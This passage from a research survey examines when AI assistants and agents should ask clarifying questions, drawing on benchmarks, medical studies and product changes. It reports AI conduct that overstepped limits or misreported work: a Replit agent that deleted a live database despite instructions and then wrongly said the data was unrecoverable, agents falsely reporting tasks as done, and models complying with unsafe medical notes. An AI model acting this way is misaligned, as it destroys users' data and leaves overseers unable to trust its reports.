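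However, the annotators did not write the questions, so their answers show which reading seemed natural to them, not what the person searching wanted. Data on what people want from their requests to chat models would have to come from the users themselves.

### Estimating the value of a question

To apply the cost rule, an assistant needs an estimate of p for each request. One simple way to get it is to ask the model. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses a prompt that lists the readings of a question and has the model assign each a probability of being the right one, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The largest probability is an estimate of p, though it may share the biases of the model's guess.

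Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, works less directly:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It generates ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The method computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread. It is zero if all ten agree.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated replies were about awards won and 20% were about nominations. For a sentence about something "on the trunk", 60% were about a car and 40% were about a storage chest. The entropy was higher in the second case, so a clarifying question was more useful.

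Intent-Sim, a method for choosing which questions to clarify, helps only modestly. When GPT-3 could clarify only 10% of the factual questions, using Intent-Sim to choose them brought 17% of the improvement available from clarifying every question. A random choice would bring 10%. For one small LLaMA-2 model, Intent-Sim brought 6%, which is worse than random. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had about the same share of clean conversations with Intent-Sim as with no instruction.

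One possible reason is that a model's samples vary too little. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that ten separate answers from a small model missed at least one reading of every ambiguous request in the Ambrosia test. If simulated replies cluster in the same way, the entropy will be low even when real users would disagree. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes. With an 80/20 split, the model should guess in the chat example and ask in the agent example, but the entropy is the same in both.

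Value-of-information methods include the stakes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model assign a probability b(θ) to each thing the user might want, θ. Let U(θ, a) be the value of action a if the user wants θ. The best the assistant can do without asking is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The model then predicts the possible replies to a question and how each would change its probabilities. The value of the question is the average of V after the reply, minus V now, and the assistant asks the question if this value exceeds c. If a right guess is worth L more than a wrong one and the reply shows which reading is right, the value is L − pL = (1 − p)L, which gives the simple rule again. The general version also covers partly informative questions and actions that suit several readings.

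Dong and colleagues tested the method on animal guessing, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The results below come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosis, where it earned 10:

| Cost of each question | Value of information | Best alternative |
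|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for each question was highest, never asking was the best alternative to the value-of-information method. With accurate estimates, that method should do at least as well on average, since it asks only when it expects a net gain. Its negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much the questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diagnosis than for animals, which is worrying because the stakes are higher in diagnosis. The researchers supplied the questions in advance and applied the same penalty to each, so the tests don't account for badly worded questions or users who grow tired.

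The method also treats the first action as final, but in ordinary chat the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for such corrections in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct answers to ambiguous factual questions, asking first often brought no benefit.

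In household planning, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. With more reasoning effort, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions and were worse at judging when one would help, so more computation alone doesn't produce these results.

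### When several agents share one person

An agent can sometimes find a missing detail itself, and a person who runs several agents can answer only one at a time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the person, who is available only some of the time.

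Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one example, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after five failures the next has only about a 2% chance. How long the agent should search before asking depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person. If an interruption is at most 1.5 times as bad as a delay of one period, the agent should ask at once. If it is eight times as bad, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

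An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. For example, a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can send the question and calculate the suppliers' costs while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do would sit idle while waiting, so it may do better to check earlier orders first. In one worked case where the agent follows the best policy, having one unit of work left raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A higher clarification rate can therefore result from good planning.

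The value of a question also depends on the other agents' tasks. In another example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task will certainly need the person, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A may then never need the person. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately always gives the best order.

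Their own policy estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average loss was 18 to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. The policy assumes that the system knows the relevant probabilities and that every reply is correct, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a real system.

### Stating an assumption or giving several answers

Stating an assumption reduces the time lost to a wrong guess, though it doesn't make the guess more likely to be right. A user who reads "taking you to mean Rochester, New York" can reject the answer without reading the list of colleges. Suppose the extra words take 2 seconds to read and cut the time lost to a wrong guess from 45 seconds to 25. Stating the assumption then takes 2 + 25(1 − p) seconds on average, where p is the probability that the guess is right. This is less than a 15-second question whenever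 p is above 48%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an assistant that states its assumptions needs to ask far less often in chat. The benefit is even greater when the user would otherwise have missed the mistake.

Timing matters more for an agent. An assumption that appears only in the final report saves none of the 30 minutes. A stated assumption can replace a question only if the agent states it before starting work, the user is there to read it, and the early steps are easy to undo.

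Giving several labelled answers works even when no reading is dominant, provided the answers are short and the right one is among them. A user can read "1982 film", "1999 film" and "2014 film", each with an actress's name beside it, faster than they can answer a question. Three long lists of colleges would take longer to read. The user also has to trust that the list is complete, but in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, GPT-5.4 covered every valid reading for only 8 to 16% of the ambiguous database requests when prompted for up to five readings.

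The paper's own model, which is much smaller and was trained with rewards for covering the valid readings, scored 74%. But on clear questions about a passage of text, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one, partly because it invented alternatives. Giving several answers can therefore burden users who asked a clear question, much as needless clarifying questions do.

The paper also compared labelled answers with a procedure that asked a clarifying question and then generated an answer for each possible reply. The labelled answers covered all the readings more often, by 74% to 63% on database requests and 61% to 55% on questions about a passage. This doesn't show that users are better off with a list, because the models had no training in writing clarifying questions and a single user needs only one right answer. The comparison also used automatic scores, whereas the workers in Lee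 and colleagues' study more often preferred a question to a list.

Giving several answers is also impractical when a question has too many readings. About 7% of AmbigQA's questions have more than five, and one has 41. For an agent, answering each further reading may mean repeating the whole task, which is reasonable for a short database query but rarely for a 30-minute run. The assistant can then show the most likely readings as options, without working out an answer for each, and let the user choose one or type something else. The user still has to reply, but clicking an option takes less effort than writing an explanation.

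## Where silent guesses are costly

If an assistant lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and the user meant Minnesota, the user sees the mistake at once and corrects it in one line. A wrong guess does more damage when the user can't see it, as when a report adds up calendar quarters instead of the fiscal ones the user wanted. It also does more damage when the action can't be undone, such as sending an email, or when the assistant builds later steps on the guess and has to redo them.

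Agents face all three problems more often than chat assistants do, so under the cost rule they should ask more readily. In one example from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work in a web browser, a simulated older user asked for a flight without giving the year. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose 2025, the passenger form failed, and the agent reported that it had arranged the checkout. A user who trusted that report would have had no reason to correct the agent.

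### How soon an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures what happens when later steps build on a guess. The researchers took 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information and gave the agent that piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions it usually needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask for the information themselves, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the agent would have noticed the gap.

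The table shows how often, in percent, at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the desired result was unclear, "input" means the data source was missing, and "constraint" means a rule or limit was missing.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
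| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped almost as much as full instructions if it came 10% of the way through, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions. In a ten-action task, those points fall after the first and third actions. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, by which the user meant CSV. Without that detail, all three models in the example produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the answer came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

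Answers about code repair kept more of their value, possibly because an agent can keep rewriting its code until it submits it. Even at 90%, learning the goal raised success from 46% to 71%. These results contradict the researchers' statement in their summary that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. Each row rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of a task and a model, so small differences may be due to chance, which probably explains why the 100% for code repair is higher than the score with full instructions.

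The study also included office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference. Even with full instructions, agents succeeded in only 20% of those cases, so a missing answer could not lower the success rate by much.

When agents were free to ask questions during the office tasks, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If agents need to know the goal as early in these tasks as they did in the tool-use tasks, these questions came much too late. The prompt also warned the models that critical information might be missing, so they would probably ask less often without that warning.

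### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent cannot always ask at the start, because it may not yet know what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around this problem, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. A query might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", or two requirements might contradict each other. The agent could ask a simulated person questions. This person supplied the missing detail if a question addressed a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

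Most gaps in the database tasks became apparent only when the agent explored the database. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it had only the written description and 61% when it could also inspect the database. Agents required to ask all their questions before starting would therefore miss many of the important ones.

The next table compares agents that received every detail at the start with agents that had to ask. All figures are percentages, and a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

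| Model | Database: solved with full details | Database: solved when asking | Database: gaps asked about | Software: solved with full details | Software: solved when asking | Software: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
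| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The collapse is this large partly because of the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary tasks fail because a model didn't ask a question. But these models did overlook many gaps they needed to fill, and between 43 and 74% of the questions they asked addressed none of the gaps.

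When they failed, the GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did notice, but in 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Recognising a problem did not reliably lead to a clarifying question, much as Su and Cardie found with factual questions.

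### When asking recovers the loss

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether asking questions can make up for missing details in software tasks. They had GPT-4o summarise 500 real issues (bug reports or change requests) so as to leave out the important details. An agent then worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with access to a simulated user who knew the missing details. In the last condition, the agent was required to ask the user questions.

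All six models solved more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, and success rose by as much as 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which may have made the questions more useful. But Claude Sonnet 4 obtained those locations in only about 12% of issues, so they can't explain much of its improvement.

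A separate experiment let the models decide whether to ask, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees:

| Model and prompt | Summaries on which it failed to ask | Full issues on which it asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask if something is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told it may ask if something is unclear | 81% | 0% |
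| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told that asking is critical to success | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either prompt | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at both kinds of decision, but it made the older Sonnet ask many needless questions. It had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. Developers therefore cannot assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

The details missing from such tasks are sometimes facts about the problem rather than about what the user wants. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed specific kinds of information from software issues and ran an open-weight agent on 700 of the edited issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error information, such as an error message, had the strongest association with failure, ahead of a missing description of the desired behavior, though the confidence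 intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. A question like "What error did you see?" may therefore be more useful than one about the user's preferences, even when the user's intention is clear.

### When asking is not enough

In the software experiments, the researchers had deleted essential information that the simulated user could supply. *PersonaCUABench*, from October 2026, uses requests that are closer to ordinary ones. Of its 74 browser tasks, 38 require finding information on live websites and 36 require an action, such as a booking, on a copy of a site. Nine models attempted each task from the original instruction and from four rewrites by simulated users. These users had profiles that included traits such as age, education and time pressure, and they could leave out requirements or add their own. The agent could ask up to five questions.

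Average completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewrites, where 1 means that the agent met every requirement. All nine models did worse, by between 28 and 45%. Li and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of the 1,230 cases in which a rewrite scored lower than the original:

| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user had asked for but got at least one requirement wrong | 59.9% |
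| The agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked for a draft or a review | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step without such a request | 9.7% |
| The agent never took up a requirement that the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

A clarifying question is the obvious remedy for the 17.1%. It might also have helped in some of the 59.9%, which include requirements the agent misread as well as work it did badly. In the 11.2%, the agent did what the user wanted and failed only when judged against the original instruction. These are shares of cases, not of lost points, so they don't show how much of the fall in completion each cause explains.

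The models seldom asked questions when users had left out the most. On the information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. On the action tasks, the rates ranged from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but many of those questions were only requests for confirmation. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were not about any requirement of the task.

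Li and colleagues then reran GPT-6 Astra, requiring it to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion on the rewritten requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, which may be chance, and it took about ten more steps per task. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those 36 tasks changed from success to failure and one from failure to success.

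Part of this result comes from the simulated users. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. A real traveller would know the year of the trip, so the experiment probably understates how much clarifying questions can help.

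Invented answers don't explain everything, though. On the information tasks, agents uncovered 33 requirements by asking about something the user had left out. They met only 10 of these, but met 61% of the same requirements when the original instruction stated them. The numbers are small, and agents may ask more often about hard tasks. Still, the result fits the larger pattern in which agents learned what the user wanted and then failed to deliver it, so missing questions explain only part of the failure.

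The simulated users often overlooked these failures. The agent's final reply misdescribed the outcome in 45% of the information cases that lost points and 26% of the action cases. After reading the reply, users judged 56% of the failed action tasks to be done. That share fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Some had wanted only a draft and were right to be satisfied at first, but others had believed a false report.

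### Medicine

Software developers can often see that an agent has gone wrong, and those in SWE-chat pushed back after almost half of their prompts, but a patient may have no way to tell. Handler, Bedi and Shah studied this risk with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026). "Premature closure" is a doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information.

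The study covers two failures, and a clarifying question can fix only one of them. In the first, the model fails to ask: it answers without a fact that the patient could have supplied. In the second, the model fails to abstain: it picks an answer even though none of the options is right.

The best evidence of models failing to ask comes from 181 health questions that doctors had marked as low-risk but lacking context. The models answered between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of them without seeking clarification. In one, a patient described recurring hand tremors with no further context, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

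These rates are high partly because of the set-up. The prompt called for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The scoring also seems to count any direct answer as a failure, even one that explains how the advice depends on the missing facts. GPT-5.4 was the main judge and also received the best score, though a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

On 180 questions that lacked context but might be urgent, the failure rate was only 5 to 36%. Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing information, but the two rates measure different things. An urgent case counted as a failure if the model gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care, so a model could pass without asking anything. That is often the right response, since someone with possible signs of a stroke should not have to answer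 questions first.

To measure failure to abstain, the researchers removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice exam questions. The models could decline to answer, but they chose a wrong option 55 to 81% of the time on one exam and 53 to 82% on the other. When a second prompt told them to abstain unless they were highly confident, the average rate of wrong answers fell from about 70% to 48% on both exams. The models had nobody to ask in this test, so the results are evidence of overconfidence, not of a reluctance to ask.

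Some of the study's hardest cases call for refusal rather than a clarifying question. One test query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, even though they already had the facts they needed to object.

Missing facts make diagnoses worse. In *MedClarify* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell when researchers hid one kind of information from patient cases, such as symptoms or laboratory results. That drop doesn't show whether a model can recover the missing facts by asking. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models in simulated consultations based on health records. Every model's diagnosis score was 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in consultations that had drawn out enough information than across all consultations. Medication safety scores hardly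 changed. The patients in the more informative consultations may also have been easier to diagnose, so the gain may not have come from better questions.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that prompting models to ask follow-up questions lowered their diagnostic performance, citing MediQ, an earlier test in which a model could request more information about a patient. A doctor's question helps because the doctor can tell which fact would change the diagnosis and knows how to use it. A model that lacks either skill may gain little from asking more often.

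### Two real incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results and panicked, though a model's later account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

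Asking Lemkin whether it could run the command on the live database would very likely have prevented this deletion, because he could have said no. But he had already made his wishes clear, so the problem was more that the agent disobeyed him than that it lacked information. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a safeguard that works even when an agent ignores its instructions.

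The same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while using Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He had asked it to move the files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Each move command then renamed a file to the missing folder's name, overwriting the previous file.

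A clarifying question would probably not have saved these files. Gupta's request was clear, but the agent wrongly assumed that the destination folder existed. If the agent had asked for permission to move the files, Gupta would presumably have agreed, since he had no reason to think the folder was missing. The agent needed to check that the folder existed before moving anything into it.

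## When assistants ask too much

Users sometimes complain that an assistant asks too many questions, but the complaint can refer to four different habits. Suppose someone tells an agent to book a hotel in Lyon for a conference. The agent might:

- ask a clarifying question before it starts, such as "Which nights do you need?";
- ask for permission, such as "May I use your saved card?";
- repeat a question during the task, by asking for the dates again after the user has given them;
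- end with an offer, such as "Would you like me to find restaurants nearby?"

Only the opening question and the repeated question are directly relevant to the clarification rate. A request for permission is about whether the agent may act. A closing offer proposes extra work after the answer, so a developer could remove every such offer without changing the rate.

Users also want many of the permission requests they get. In the action tasks of PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues found that when users had asked to review the work first, agents asked them something in 78% of cases, mostly to get confirmation. When users had told the agent to act, it asked in 16% of cases.

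### How research assistants came to ask first

The best-known assistant that asks first is deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a long report. In *The UX of Deep Research*, Benson (2025) wrote that, as of April that year, the system usually replied to a report request immediately with clarifying questions. It then worked until the report was done and, in Benson's experience, never asked another question.

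OpenAI designed deep research so that a separate model, such as GPT-4.1, first asks about the user's preferences, goals and constraints, according to its developer guide, *Deep research*. A model then combines the request and the replies into a detailed prompt for the research model, which may work for tens of minutes. A few short questions are easy to justify before a run that long. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason for IntentRL, their method of training research agents to clarify a request before they start.

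OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* uses the request "help me plan a trip to france" as an example. Without more details, the research model has to cover many kinds of trip, so the report tends to be longer and take more time to produce. In the example, the user then supplies a month, two cities, a budget, a travelling companion and some interests. Developers using the model can leave out the clarifying questions, which OpenAI says aren't needed if the prompt is detailed enough.

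The questions may also have helped build trust. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, which introduces an interview with two of the product's leads, lists them among the decisions that do so. This trust is a mixed benefit, since Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions checked the result less carefully.

In 2026, OpenAI shifted the emphasis in deep research from questions to a plan. From February 10, users could edit a research plan before the work began and redirect the research as it ran (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The company announced that it would remove the older version on March 26. The new version "may ask clarifying questions" alongside the plan, according to its help page, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. By September, users could also start deep research in ChatGPT Work, the company's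 product for longer tasks, and steer it as it ran (OpenAI, 2026).

The plan shows what the assistant has assumed, so it helps only if the user reads it before the work starts. SEO Notebook reports in an undated note for marketers that the opening questions had disappeared and that users had to click "edit" before a countdown ran out. This source is weak and partly conflicts with OpenAI's help page, but a short countdown would make the plan much less useful to someone who had turned to other work.

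Other products keep the questions but make them optional. CAIJ, a legal information centre in Quebec, offers a research tool that may suggest questions to narrow a query. Users can skip these questions if their original query is precise enough, according to CAIJ's *What are clarification questions for?* (2026).

### What users have complained about

There are few public complaints about clarifying questions. When people complain about assistants' questions, it is mostly about offers of more help at the end of a reply. An article in the Hindustan Times on October 10, 2026 called chatbots "insufferable" for repeating requests, praising trivial choices and constantly asking whether the user needed more information. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a high school teacher formally complained about "forced follow-up suggestions" in GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. Neither complaint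 is about questions asked before a task.

On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, that reduced teasers such as "If you want…". On May 5 it replaced that model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it said "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". OpenAI doesn't say whether it meant clarifying questions, closing offers or both. TechRadar's *OpenAI finally fixed the most annoying thing about ChatGPT* reported that replies no longer habitually ended with unnecessary questions, which suggests that the reduction included closing offers.

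Users who tell a model to stop making these offers may also lose useful questions. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that telling ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions didn't work, but a stricter instruction never to end a response with a question did. Clarifying questions usually come at the end of a response, so the same instruction could make the model silently guess what the user means.

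OpenAI has also reduced requests for permission. From September 14, 2026, ChatGPT by default stopped asking for permission each time it used data from newly connected health records, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to allow this. That is better evidence of what users want than a few angry posts, but it doesn't show how they feel about clarifying questions. The company presented the editable research plan as a way to give users more control, not as a response to complaints about questions.

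### Limiting the number of questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent may ask only a fixed number of questions. Eight models handled customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, and shopping tasks in a simulated online store. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who began with a general request and gave details only when asked. One shopper asked for "milks & creams" without specifying the dietary requirements, package size or price limit.

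With no limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 messages per session that asked the customer for something optional. About three-quarters of these were clarifications, and the rest were confirmations and suggestions. Over half of the messages contained several questions, so customers faced about 5.4 questions per session. These counts exclude exchanges that the company's rules required, such as identity checks.

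They then estimated how much of the user's attention the questions in a session took up:

attention cost = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the question is, from 0 to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol scored both. A question gets a high v only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it but hasn't already, and the agent can't look it up. With r = 16 and v = 8, the penalty for a question is 1.4 units. For an equally readable question about a price shown on the product page, with v = 0, it would be 2.2.

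To check this measure against human judgment, two professional annotators read 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Question value alone matched their judgments 74% of the time, and reading effort alone 57%. But the pairs differed much more in value than in reading effort, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether badly written questions tire people. The annotators were also reading transcripts, which is different from being interrupted.

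The results of the limits, averaged over the eight models and four kinds of task, were:

| Questions allowed | Messages with optional questions, per session | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
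| None | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Agents that asked nothing already earned 72% of the reward, so keeping 86 to 94% is a larger loss than it sounds. Questions added 14 points, and a limit of one question eliminated about half of that gain. The savings are also smaller if the required exchanges are counted at one unit each, ranging from 17% with a limit of three questions to 38% with a limit of one.

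Whether it is worth limiting an assistant's questions depends on how many points of reward a user would give up to save one unit of attention. At one point per unit, unlimited questions give the best average result. At three points, a limit of two questions is best, and unlimited questions are barely better than none.

The kind of task also matters. In the shopping tasks, a single question preserved 93% of the gain from asking, because one message could cover several requirements. In the three customer-service areas, it preserved only 20 to 35%. The researchers also tested five models on difficult research questions, where the simulated user had 2 to 20 clues to a hidden answer. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% on average and lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6. So a tight limit may suit customer service better than research, though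 real users who want a report usually have preferences to share rather than clues.

### Asking more often does not mean gaining more

The models differed greatly in how much their questions achieved when they could ask as many as they liked:

| Model | Attention cost per session | Reward gained by asking (points) | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 7.75 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.72 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
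| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.49 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.29 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4.08 | 29.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.31 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.95 | 23.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.82 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between how much of the user's attention a model takes up and how much it gains is about 0.1. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but individual models differ widely. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 messages with questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9.

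The office tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* show a similar mismatch. GPT-5.2 asked in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its questions were more specific. It might ask whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, while Claude asked what format the user wanted. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models may differ in their ability to do the work, so the gap doesn't show that the questions did harm.

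A single limit on questions therefore won't suit every model. At three points of reward per unit of attention cost, GPT-6 Astra did best with three questions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. A developer who sets the same limit for all of them will block useful questions from some models and allow poor ones from others.

### Why assistants over-ask

Developers can cause over-asking by telling a model to clarify without saying when a question is worth the user's time. In its sample prompt for research assistants, OpenAI tells the model to ask about each essential missing detail, "even if it feels obvious or typical". It also warns against over-asking and recommends three to six questions. Because that range excludes zero, a user with a clear request may still get three questions unless the developer skips the clarification step. Dutta and colleagues'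 instruction to clarify everything had a similar defect.

A compulsory round of questions can still help. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. When the agents had to ask a round of questions, they asked for more of the details that only the user knew and completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary.

Telling an assistant how many questions it may ask can lead it to ask more. When Zhang and colleagues told shopping agents that they could ask up to three questions, the demand on users' attention was 10% higher than with no limit. Enforcing the limit could only reduce the number of questions, so the models must have responded to its mention in the prompt. A simple instruction to ask sparingly worked better for shopping, but across all four kinds of task it reduced the demand on attention by only 16%.

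Setting a threshold also requires a good estimate of what a question is worth. A version of the value-of-information method that measured certainty instead of expected reward raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward by two points. In a sample from three GPT models, the best available question passed the threshold 82% of the time, and among approved questions the estimated value had no correlation with the judge's score. This shows that a model can follow a rule for asking and still ask too much because it overestimates the value of its questions, though the altered version's failure doesn't count against the original method.

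Testing with simulated users may hide the problem, because a simulated customer answers the tenth question as readily as the first and never leaves the chat. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, unlimited asking earned the highest average reward in all four kinds of task, so a developer who looked only at reward would have chosen it. The paper's simulated customers also withheld information, which made questions more necessary. When customers followed the original instructions of the customer-service tests, attention cost without a limit on questions was 47% lower for GPT-6 Astra and 24% lower for GPT-4.1. Nobody knows which version is closer to how real customers behave.

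Some tests now check directly for needless questions. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, flags an agent that repeats itself, asks about something already in the task description, or asks three or more questions for little improvement. Without such checks, a developer could train or select a model that asks too much and see only a better score. This could plausibly cause over-asking in commercial products, but these studies do not trace any product's behavior to it.

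There is stronger evidence that models lose track of or overlook information they have been given. In PersonaCUABench, over half of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had already stated. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the agent keeps a word-for-word record of the user's answers and checks each proposed question against it before asking, replacing or dropping the question. At the same limits, this lowered attention cost by another 13% but also lowered reward by 0.8 points.

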